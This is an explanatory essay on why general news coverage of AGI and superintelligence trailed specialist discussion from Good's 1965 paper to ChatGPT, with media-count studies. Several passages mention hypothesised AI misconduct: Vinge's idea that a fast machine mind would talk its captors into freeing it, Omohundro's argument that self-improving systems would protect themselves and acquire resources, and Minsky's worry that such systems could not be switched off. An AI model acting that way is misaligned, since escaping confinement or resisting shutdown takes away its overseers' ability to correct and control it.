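# Why news coverage of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence came later than specialist discussion

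## The ideas, the people who discussed them first, and what counts as a delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. From the 1960s onward, researchers, science-fiction writers, futurists and later bloggers argued about whether anyone could build such a machine, and what would happen if machines then surpassed their makers. For most of that time, general-audience newspapers, magazines and broadcasters covered the subject only occasionally. It became regular news after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. By then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had worked on the dangers of such machines for about twenty years. In its own history, MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with starting a much wider discussion of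 extinction from AI than before.

People who followed the earlier specialist discussion often call the gap before news coverage a delay, and some call it a failure of the press. Whether either description is fair depends on which idea they mean, who had it first, and what kind of coverage was missing.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Most AI products before 2022 were also good at only one job. An AGI would be closer to what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970, a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers who thought, around the time of Deep Blue, that their field had lost sight of the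 goal of building such a machine.

The term "artificial general intelligence" is much newer than the idea. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls looking for a book title in about 2002 and taking the phrase from a former employee, Shane Legg. He later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in 1997. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that such work had so far "kept a very low profile" among scientists and had lacked a name. A search for "AGI" in newspaper archives from before about 2007 will therefore turn up mostly tax stories, where it stands for adjusted gross income, even if reporters were writing about thinking machines at the time.

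People also use the term AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and placed ChatGPT at a low one, "emerging AGI", which blurs the old contrast between AGI and ordinary products. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. In *When I (was ?) build(ing) AGI*, Joanna Bryson, who joined a project to build a humanlike robot at MIT in 1993, remembers talk of AGI as a way of telling other AI researchers that they had failed.

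Superintelligence is a stronger idea. It means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. A program that reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist is a useful product and a reasonable news story. A superintelligence would outdo both the radiologist and the engineers who wrote the program, so it could write a better program.

The singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee. Reporters covering ordinary technology news assume that next year will look much like this one, as when they review a voice assistant that improves on a rival's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected that assumption to fail. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century.

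Existential risk, a phrase often used with these three, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is a separate claim, since many people have expected superintelligence without expecting it to kill anyone.

### Who was talking, and to how many

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000.

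Vinge's own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the singularity, an opinion column in the science magazine *Omni*, to January 1983. His better-known essay followed ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also predicted that critics of machine minds would have "good press" for a while yet. He thought they had a point, since it was probably foolish to expect a machine to match a human brain until hardware was as powerful as one.

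By then people were discussing these ideas online. The Extropians, a largely Californian group devoted to life extension, free markets and technology without limits, had started a magazine in 1988. A notice from the Extropy Institute dates their email list to 1991. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British Sunday newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds some 256,000 messages from twenty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, conceded that the quality on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but held that the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in printed books or journals. Bostrom was not a neutral judge, since he had co-founded a related body in 1998, the World Transhumanist Association,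 which had about 3,000 members by 2005.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the Extropian list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as July 27, 2000. The institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, initially aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a machine human values was an unsolved problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

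The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a wider public with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and the next year he, the institute and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Ronald Bailey (2007) reported about 600 people at the second summit, and Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 at the fourth, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Not all of them came for the AI, since the programme also covered ageing research, brain implants and personal genomics.

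The blogs' audience figures are larger but harder to interpret. Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson ran, had half a million distinct reader visits in its first year, according to Hanson's post *Overcoming Bias After One Year*. Yudkowsky, who wrote there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, put the traffic at around a quarter of a million pageviews a month. LessWrong split off from it in February 2009, and *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (2017) records 52.2 million pageviews over those eight years, or a little over half a million a month. But LessWrong's three most-viewed posts were "Don't Get Offended", "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination", so the traffic figures are weak evidence of how many people were reading about AGI.

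Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave the argument about danger its best-known book-length form. It came almost half a century after Good's paper.

Until about 2006, the organised audiences that anyone counted ranged from several hundred people to a few thousand. A national newspaper was not neglecting a club of 360 people when it put the club on the cover of its magazine. But headcounts don't show how important some of the people attending would become. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists a 2010 talk by Demis Hassabis on "a new approach to AGI" and another that year by Shane Legg. The two were among the founders of DeepMind, which became Google's main AI laboratory. A reporter at that conference would have had no easy way to pick them out from the other speakers, some of whom talked about regenerating mice.

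### Specialists who disagreed

A reporter who wanted to explain what specialists believed would also have had to choose among them. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity talk into three schools. The first, whose best-known member was Kurzweil, held that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can predict roughly when each advance will come. Vinge's school held that nobody can predict anything after minds greater than our own arrive. The third, Good's and Yudkowsky's, expected self-improving machines to abruptly become far more capable. The strong forms of these views contradict one another. Extending Kurzweil's curves to 2099 means predicting what Vinge says nobody can, and assuming that the curves will continue through an event that, on Good's argument, would break them.

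They disagreed just as much about whether to look forward to it. Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results and suspected it might not be the worst. K. Eric Drexler, known for work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine such machines and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was hopeless, because a mind running a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk them into something that set it free.

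The speakers in Bailey's report from the 2007 Summit held the whole range of views. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, asked the audience to picture the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working around the clock on ageing, and thought such AI would quite likely come in under five years. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could put them in competition with people. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted the premise and pointed out that world output and life expectancy showed no sign of accelerating. Bostrom had reported two years earlier that even some committed transhumanists thought AI would never bring any very sudden change.

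Anyone who claims that journalists ignored specialists who were right has to say which specialists, because some forecasts were wrong. Voss's five-year forecast expired in 2012, and the twentieth century ended without the machine Good had expected.

### Three ways to be late

The simplest delay is in *first coverage*, the earliest report on an idea in a mainstream outlet. *Sustained coverage* is regular reporting by several outlets that does not depend on a single event. *Serious treatment* is reporting that examines a claim as possibly true, whether or not the reporter accepts it.

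An outlet can easily be early with a first story and late with a serious one, because the two take different work. In 1995, McClellan spent a weekend in Los Angeles with the Extropians for *The Observer*, and the headline material called them a "cult". The story is funny and fairly warm, and McClellan didn't need to judge whether a computer could ever hold a human mind, because the oddness of people who thought so was enough to write about. To go further, he would have needed scientists able to judge the claim and an editor willing to pay for a less amusing article. He had a lead, since he mentions near the end that researchers in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, but he doesn't pursue it. The article covers immortality and uploading minds but not superintelligence, so it is early coverage of the group but not of the idea that later made news.

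Bailey's 2007 article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, by contrast, treats the subject seriously. It explains the three schools, reports Norvig's objections and Kurzweil's reply, and considers whether governments should control the technology. But it was one writer's report on one weekend conference, so it was not sustained coverage.

Some cases are harder to classify. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a blogger for the magazine first lists Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines among things he finds "preposterous", next to a geneticist's belief in the resurrection, and then lets Yudkowsky explain them. Readers get the explanation only after the blogger has told them what to think of it. Yudkowsky complained about this kind of reception in 2007, when he wrote that people read a blog post about a newspaper article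 on the singularity and took away only that some nerds had a religion. By his account, newspapers were already covering the subject, but readers were missing the argument.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Counting to ChatGPT's release in 2022, the gap is 57 years from Good's paper, 29 from Vinge's essay and eight from Bostrom's book. It seems unreasonable to fault an editor for missing a paper in a technical series in 1965. The case against the press is stronger from about 2005, when journalists had a popular book to review and soon a yearly conference to attend.

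### Which outlets count as mainstream

Mainstream outlets are the newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and news agencies that serve a general audience. They include *The Observer* and *Forbes*, a business magazine with a broad readership, but not mailing lists, LessWrong or the institutes' own pages. *Reason* is better left out too, since it is aimed at readers with particular political views. Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni* is also excluded because, although the magazine had a large readership, a column by the idea's own advocate is not reporting.

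*Wired*, *New Scientist* and *Vox* fall between the specialist and the general press. *Wired* is a national magazine, but its writers were close to the specialists. In June 1999 Alex Heard, one of its editors, asked the Extropians list for story ideas and people to interview for an issue on futurism (Heard, 1999, *Question from Wired magazine*). An early *Wired* article therefore shows that journalists could find these ideas, but is much weaker evidence that the general public would come across them. *New Scientist* employs reporters and sells on newsstands, but to people who already want to read about science. *Vox* is a general news site, but its Future Perfect section, which began in 2018, took its subjects largely from effective altruism, a movement that already ranked AI among the world's most important problems. Counting the three as mainstream would make general coverage seem to start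 earlier than it did, and leaving them out would hide some of the best early reporting, so they belong in a group of their own.

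## What mainstream outlets published before ChatGPT

In July 1958, seven years before Good's paper, *The New York Times* ran two stories in one week about the Perceptron, a machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to one, a short wire report from Washington, the US Navy was paying for the work and expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The other, published on July 13, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The Perceptron was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for perceiving and sorting images, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

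A general newspaper therefore reported the idea of a humanlike machine very early, but it relied on claims from the people building and funding the machine. Six years later, the Perceptron was still getting better at recognising letters and numbers.

### Fortune and Life, 1964 and 1970

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, listed three fears about computers. Gilbert Burck wrote that columnists and commentators worried mostly about unemployment. Some scientists worried that people would hand moral and political decisions to machines because the answers were so neat. Some people feared that computers would become intelligent enough to push humans into a humiliating second place.

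Burck spent most of the article on whether that last fear made sense, and put the question to leading researchers. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that consistently beat him. Samuel expected that programs would one day direct a machine to design and build a more powerful machine, the step Good's argument depends on. Unlike Good, he concluded that a machine would do this only after someone had shown it how, and that this person would need to understand more than the machine did. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, disagreed and expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

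As one of his reassurances, Burck repeated an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a quintillion dollars, even at five cents a cell and a cent a connection. But he had just written that the brain has 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each. At those prices, the copy would cost about $10 billion, less than the United States spent on going to the Moon.

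Burck sided with Samuel and told his readers that people would remain dominant. He still treated the claim seriously, setting it out, giving its supporters space and explaining why he doubted it. His article appeared a year before *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

The next big magazine story had a much more excited tone. On November 20, 1970, *Life* ran Brad Darrach's "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person" (Darrach, 1970), which described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that found a platform, pushed a ramp against it, rolled up the ramp and shoved a block off the top. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers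 found this a little wishful and commonly said it would take 15 years.

The article then follows Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, which Darrach got from researchers at MIT. Minsky feared this process could get out of control. He said people could not simply switch off a system that ran a country's economy or defences, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and because the Russians were only about three years behind. If people were lucky, he said, the machines might keep them as pets. The 1970 *Life* article outlined the case that Bostrom made in his book 44 years later.

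It is unclear how much of this Minsky said. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, collected complaints about the article. Minsky denied the three-to-eight-year forecast as soon as he saw it in print, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". The prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, which people still attribute to him, comes from the same disputed passage. Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, said his team was changing computers during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him. The article also made plainer mistakes, such as leaving the "e" out of the robot's name, Shakey, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Darrach wrote that the robot was ready to explore the Moon alone for months, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor.

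Other evidence supports Minsky on the date. Burck reported a forecast of 30 years from 1964, which would be 1994, and in 1967 Minsky had written of "a generation". The cautious view among his colleagues was also longer than 15 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The spiral and the off switch are harder to judge. Raphael said that many of Darrach's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, but he didn't list them, and Minsky had said elsewhere that machines might surpass people.

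The main source for the fullest early account of superintelligence in a mass magazine disowned it. Researchers who felt cheated by *Life* may have been warier of the next reporter, though that is a guess. There is better evidence that they had less to tell reporters. On Muehlhauser's reading, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something for the next few decades. When excitement returned in the early 1980s, it was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. A reporter who visited the field then would have found a good business story unrelated to machines outthinking people, about an expert system that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year.

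Mainstream outlets did cover the subject during these thirty years, but only rarely. *The New York Times* and *The Christian Science Monitor* reviewed Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, after it came out in 1990, and *The Observer* sent McClellan to report on the Extropians in 1995.

### A month of Bill Joy

The next burst of coverage came in spring 2000. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote the cover essay for the April issue of *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Joy traced his unease to a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. The argument thus came from a specialist, through someone reporters already knew.

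Newspapers covered Joy's article before the magazine was on sale. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000), published in *The Washington Post* on March 12, reported that Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Markoff (2000) covered the article in *The New York Times* the next day. On March 14, *The Globe and Mail* published *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000), which opened with "supersmart machines" forcing mankind into extinction. A month later, the *Los Angeles Times* published *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* (Piller, 2000), about the reaction to Joy's article.

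None of these reporters mocked Joy, and two explained that his standing made the warning news. Garreau found it striking because Joy had invented much of the technology, and quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand calling him "the adult in the room". John Markoff wrote that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Vinge had published much the same thought about machines seven years earlier, and Moravec and Kurzweil had written whole books.

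Once Joy had won coverage, though, reporters mostly vouched for him rather than examining his argument. Markoff wrote one sentence about how superintelligent machines might compete with their creators for resources, and another naming recent books on the subject. He also asked two outsiders for comment. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's technology chief, said people had always made apocalyptic predictions because change frightens them. Danny Hillis, who had founded a supercomputer company, remarked on how unusual Joy was. Neither addressed whether anyone could build such a machine in the comments Markoff quoted.

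*Wired*'s July letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), gives the clearest but least neutral measure of the reaction to Joy's essay. The editors reported responses from newspapers, magazines and television networks in America and abroad, as well as from members of Congress and President Clinton's circle. They quoted *The Times* of London as reporting that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, a comparison Joy himself had made in his telephone interview with Garreau. In *Joy, to the World*, the columnist Virginia Postrel called the essay a "childish manifesto" and attributed the fuss to *Wired*'s "hype machine".

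Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News article from early April, that Joy's essay had created "an instant media buzz" but no broad concern in Silicon Valley, and Joy agreed. The roboticist Hans Moravec didn't dispute the forecast. He thought people would turn into robots and that this was desirable. The computer scientist John Koza pointed out that researchers had already discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Editors had little to follow up on, because no company changed course and no government proposed a ban. The essay also covered three technologies, and two of them offered more visible news than superintelligence, which nobody could photograph. Dolly the cloned sheep was already famous, and people were arguing about genetically modified food.

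### Television, immortality and a centre in Cambridge

British coverage over the next two decades is easier to trace than American coverage, thanks to Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched a news database for British articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and read the results. The earliest appeared in *The Daily Telegraph* on October 23, 2007, under a headline that began "We will have the power of the gods".

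The article was prompted by a BBC Four series, *Visions of the Future*, presented by the physicist Michio Kaku. Kaku told readers that science was passing from an age of discovery to an age of mastery, and listed the ordinary computer as a form of artificial intelligence that people had already created. His guests included Kurzweil and Bostrom, so the optimistic and worried sides of the argument had both reached television. Nerlich read the article's mood as hype. It described the wonders in Kaku's programme but did not explain Bostrom's worries about what could go wrong with a superintelligence.

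Kurzweil's name does not appear in Nerlich's collection after 2007, and the next year she discusses is 2012. Some of this gap comes from her search, which would miss a journalist who wrote "extinction" where a philosopher would write "existential risk", as Garreau had. American outlets did publish on the subject in those years. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 on a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. That December the men's magazine *GQ* put the singularity on its cover with the line "It's Almost Here – Now Things Get Really Freaky". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* notes that the line ran under a risqué picture of the singer Rihanna.

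The biggest story of the period was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which was on the cover of every edition of *Time* worldwide for February 21, 2011. Lev Grossman's article began with Kurzweil's 1965 appearance on a television game show and then described his forecasts. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* reprints the timetable. Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s and computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. He expected that by 2045 the world would have about a billion times as much artificial intelligence as all the human intelligence that existed in 2011.

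Grossman called the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", but admitted that it sounded preposterous and asked readers to suppress the "intellectual gag reflex" it sets off. His ending, which the Foresight Institute quotes at length, is more guarded. He writes that Kurzweil and his allies might turn out to be like the Founding Fathers, or their ideas might look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland. Time's editors were less careful. Their summary on the contents page says, without qualification, that "we're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge".

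People who already followed the subject were mostly pleased. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, called the coverage "generally favorable", and Reason's writer found it "pretty respectful". The sharpest criticism came from the technology site The Next Web on the day the story appeared. *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) complained that Grossman had consulted no more than one scholar in the field and had nothing new for anyone who had been paying attention. It also criticized him for leaving out the pessimists, such as Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, who saw an unfriendly machine intelligence as a threat to humanity.

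The complaint about the pessimists is the important one. By 2011 the Singularity Institute had been working on the danger for most of a decade, yet the most prominent article so far on its subject was about living forever. Immortality makes a better cover story than a technical problem about machine goals, and Kurzweil was much better known than Vassar. But a reader who knew the singularity from *Time* would have taken it for a hopeful prediction about health and computing power, and been puzzled three years later to find physicists calling it a threat. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* did warn that the species might become obsolete, but it reduced the story to five extreme predictions.

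Much of the attention in those weeks was on Kurzweil himself, and coverage of that kind depends on one person's schedule. *USA Today* had interviewed him the day before, and The Next Web and Big Think both recommended *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him.

People worried about advanced AI got news coverage of their own in November 2012, when Cambridge University announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies, but it gave British reporters an institution at a famous university and a titled scientist they could call, which they had lacked before. Nerlich found that Rees and the centre dominated the discussion for some time.

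AI was only one of the centre's four threats, along with climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. *The Sunday Times* quoted Rees that month on environmental damage, and on pandemics and computer breakdowns that spread through a networked world. Readers were hearing about superintelligence as one existential risk among several.

### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

On May 1, 2014, *The Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Their starting point was the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which groups fight over the future of AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake in history".

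With this article, the danger argument reached a national newspaper separately from immortality and nanotechnology. It was still commentary by advocates. *The Independent* published it, but no reporter tested the claim. That makes it more like Vinge's *Omni* column than Burck's feature, although it had a newspaper's readership and far more famous signatories.

In 2014 Elon Musk, then best known for the electric-car company Tesla, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He later called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared AI research to "summoning the demon". Newspapers reused these phrases for years. From 2015 onwards, Musk appeared more often in the British articles Nerlich collected, alongside Rees and Bostrom. The *Financial Times* cited his nuclear comparison again in December 2015, in an article that also contains her collection's first mention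 of OpenAI, then a new nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others.

Mainstream outlets often mentioned superintelligence in stories about something else. In the summer of 2015, Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In August 2017, Musk and 115 other specialists called for a similar ban. A weapon can pick its own target without general intelligence, and someone can fear it without accepting Good's argument. Yet *The Sunday Times* reported the first letter together with Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and *The Guardian* reported the second with a reminder of Musk's views on extinction. The letters were the news, as dated events with many signatories, and superintelligence was background. This coverage kept the idea of superintelligence in circulation but blurred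 it with the separate concern about autonomous weapons.

A few people tried to draw the distinction. In *The Guardian* in January 2015, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued that simple programs working at a large enough scale could be an existential risk without being able to reflect, much as Ebola does damage without a mind. Nerlich thought Shadbolt was alone in making this argument.

The most thorough piece of journalism from these years is probably "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker* of November 2015. It was long enough to explain how the argument in *Superintelligence* works and what kind of person spends a career on it. It also included the views of working AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who then thought superintelligent machines were decades away, so even an unconvinced reader could understand the disagreement.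 Tim Adams wrote a similar, shorter piece for *The Guardian* in June 2016, quoting Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

Some of the coverage was skeptical. In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, a reporter at *Vox*, went to a conference of effective altruists expecting to hear about malaria nets. Instead he found Bostrom, Russell and Musk discussing AI takeover on a main panel, and he wrote an article worrying that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a valuable movement. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He remembers reasoning that if the danger were real, more than one small community would be worried about it, and computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be acting. Matthews now works for the successor to Open Philanthropy,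 which funds AI safety research, so he has a stake in who turned out to be right. But his account of his own thinking is specific and unflattering, and there's little reason to doubt it.

In December 2018, *Vox*'s new Future Perfect section published Kelsey Piper's explainer "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". Piper organised the argument as questions a sceptical reader might ask. The piece was not prompted by a film, a letter or a famous person. Coverage without such a prompt was rare, though *Vox* falls between the specialist and the general press.

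News outlets covered progress in AI separately from warnings about it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, in front of the world's press. The match had a set date and a clear result, so reporters could cover it without taking a position on where the technology was heading. When a successor, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game from the rules alone in October 2017, Anjana Ahuja connected the two stories in the *Financial Times*. "Boy, can the demon play Go," she wrote, joking about Musk's warning, which was already a catchphrase.

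British newspapers mentioned the idea in most years from 2014 to 2022. In February 2018 *The Independent* covered a report by 26 experts on malicious uses of AI, saying it painted "a terrifying picture" of the next ten years. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, *The Guardian* introduced the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord as one of "a tiny number of academics" who assess existential risks. Ord had just published *The Precipice*, and considered catastrophe more likely from AI with the wrong goals than from climate change. The press was no longer silent on the subject, as it had been after 1970, but its coverage was not sustained. Nearly every article was prompted by a new book, letter, film or game, and the same few people were quoted repeatedly.

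The last big AI story before ChatGPT came in June 2022, when Nitasha Tiku reported in *The Washington Post* that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. Google disagreed and put him on leave. News outlets around the world picked up the story, and most of the argument that followed was about whether a program could have feelings. Whether LaMDA was a step towards AGI got less attention. But Lemoine published transcripts, which gave readers a rare chance to see what a machine had written and form their own opinion.

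Martin Rees had been warning about human extinction since 2003. In September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told *The Sunday Telegraph* that people were "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence".

### From the specialist source to the first report

The gap between specialist discussion and *first coverage* is much shorter than the decades people usually assume, at least for the older ideas. Each date in the third column is the latest possible date of first coverage, since earlier articles may exist.

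| Idea | Specialist source | Mainstream coverage by | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with the full range of human abilities | Herbert Simon's talk, 1957 | *The New York Times* on the Perceptron, 1958 | 1 |
| Machines that design better machines | Good's first statement, 1959 | Burck in *Fortune*, 1964 | 5 |
| The singularity, by name | Vinge's column in *Omni*, 1983 | Newspaper reviews of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | 22 |
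| AI as an "existential risk", in those words | Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, 2003 | *The Daily Telegraph*, 2007 | 4 |

Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind within "a visible future". The Navy's hopes for the Perceptron were a looser version of that prediction. A stricter reader might instead count Burck's report, which properly covered the views of Simon and his critics, as the first coverage, and the gap would then be seven years. Good's date could also be earlier, since Muehlhauser found him describing an "explosion" of machine-designed machines in a 1959 report, six years before the famous paper. Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense is one of several possible starting points for the fourth row.

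The singularity is the only idea that took a generation to get from a specialist's column to the newspapers, and that is true only if we count from when it was named. Darrach had described the idea to readers of *Life* in 1970, thirteen years before Vinge named it.

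## How large the gap was, as far as it can be counted

Dates of first coverage show when newspapers picked up an idea, but measuring how much they then wrote about it requires counting articles. Researchers have published such counts since at least 2017, nearly all of them for AI in general, a much broader subject than AGI or superintelligence. General outlets wrote little about AI before 2009, clearly more from about 2016, and far more after ChatGPT came out. In the few counts that separate out fears of extinction or loss of control, these fears appear in only a small share of AI stories, both before and after ChatGPT.

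### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The longest count covers a single newspaper. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched every article that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, separately rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. The list included the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

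AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, when the industry failed to deliver what it had promised, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why, but they point to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting of AI researchers. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

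The share of AI articles that mentioned worry about losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. This result is the most relevant to the delay but also one of the least reliable. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles annually. With numbers that small, a few extra articles can change a year's figure a great deal.

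Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if at least one of the three workers had marked it. They had tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, by rereading every paragraph that any worker had marked, and found that about one in five was wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but also 41% of the genuine mentions, which they decided was too many to lose. If the same error rate applied to loss of control, about 190 of the 231 mentions would be real.

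### When the coverage grew

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched five newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They sampled 399 articles in proportion to each year's total, so the sample also shows how coverage grew. Their percentages imply that 10 of the articles came from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. Coverage therefore rose about fourteenfold between 2014 and 2018, well before ChatGPT was released.

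Their total is less certain, because they report 2,485 articles but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. Two-thirds of those 2,211 came from *The New York Times* and only 14 from the *New York Post*, so this is largely another count of articles in the *Times*.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used a stricter test, counting articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* only if the ProQuest news database listed AI as a main subject. There were very few from 2010 to 2015. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. Fast and Horvitz may date the take-off earlier, to 2009, because they counted any article with a relevant paragraph, and reporters can mention AI in passing for years before editors run many stories about it.

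AI coverage in these three newspapers fell after 2019, even though OpenAI released GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020. This suggests that press coverage did not simply follow the technology.

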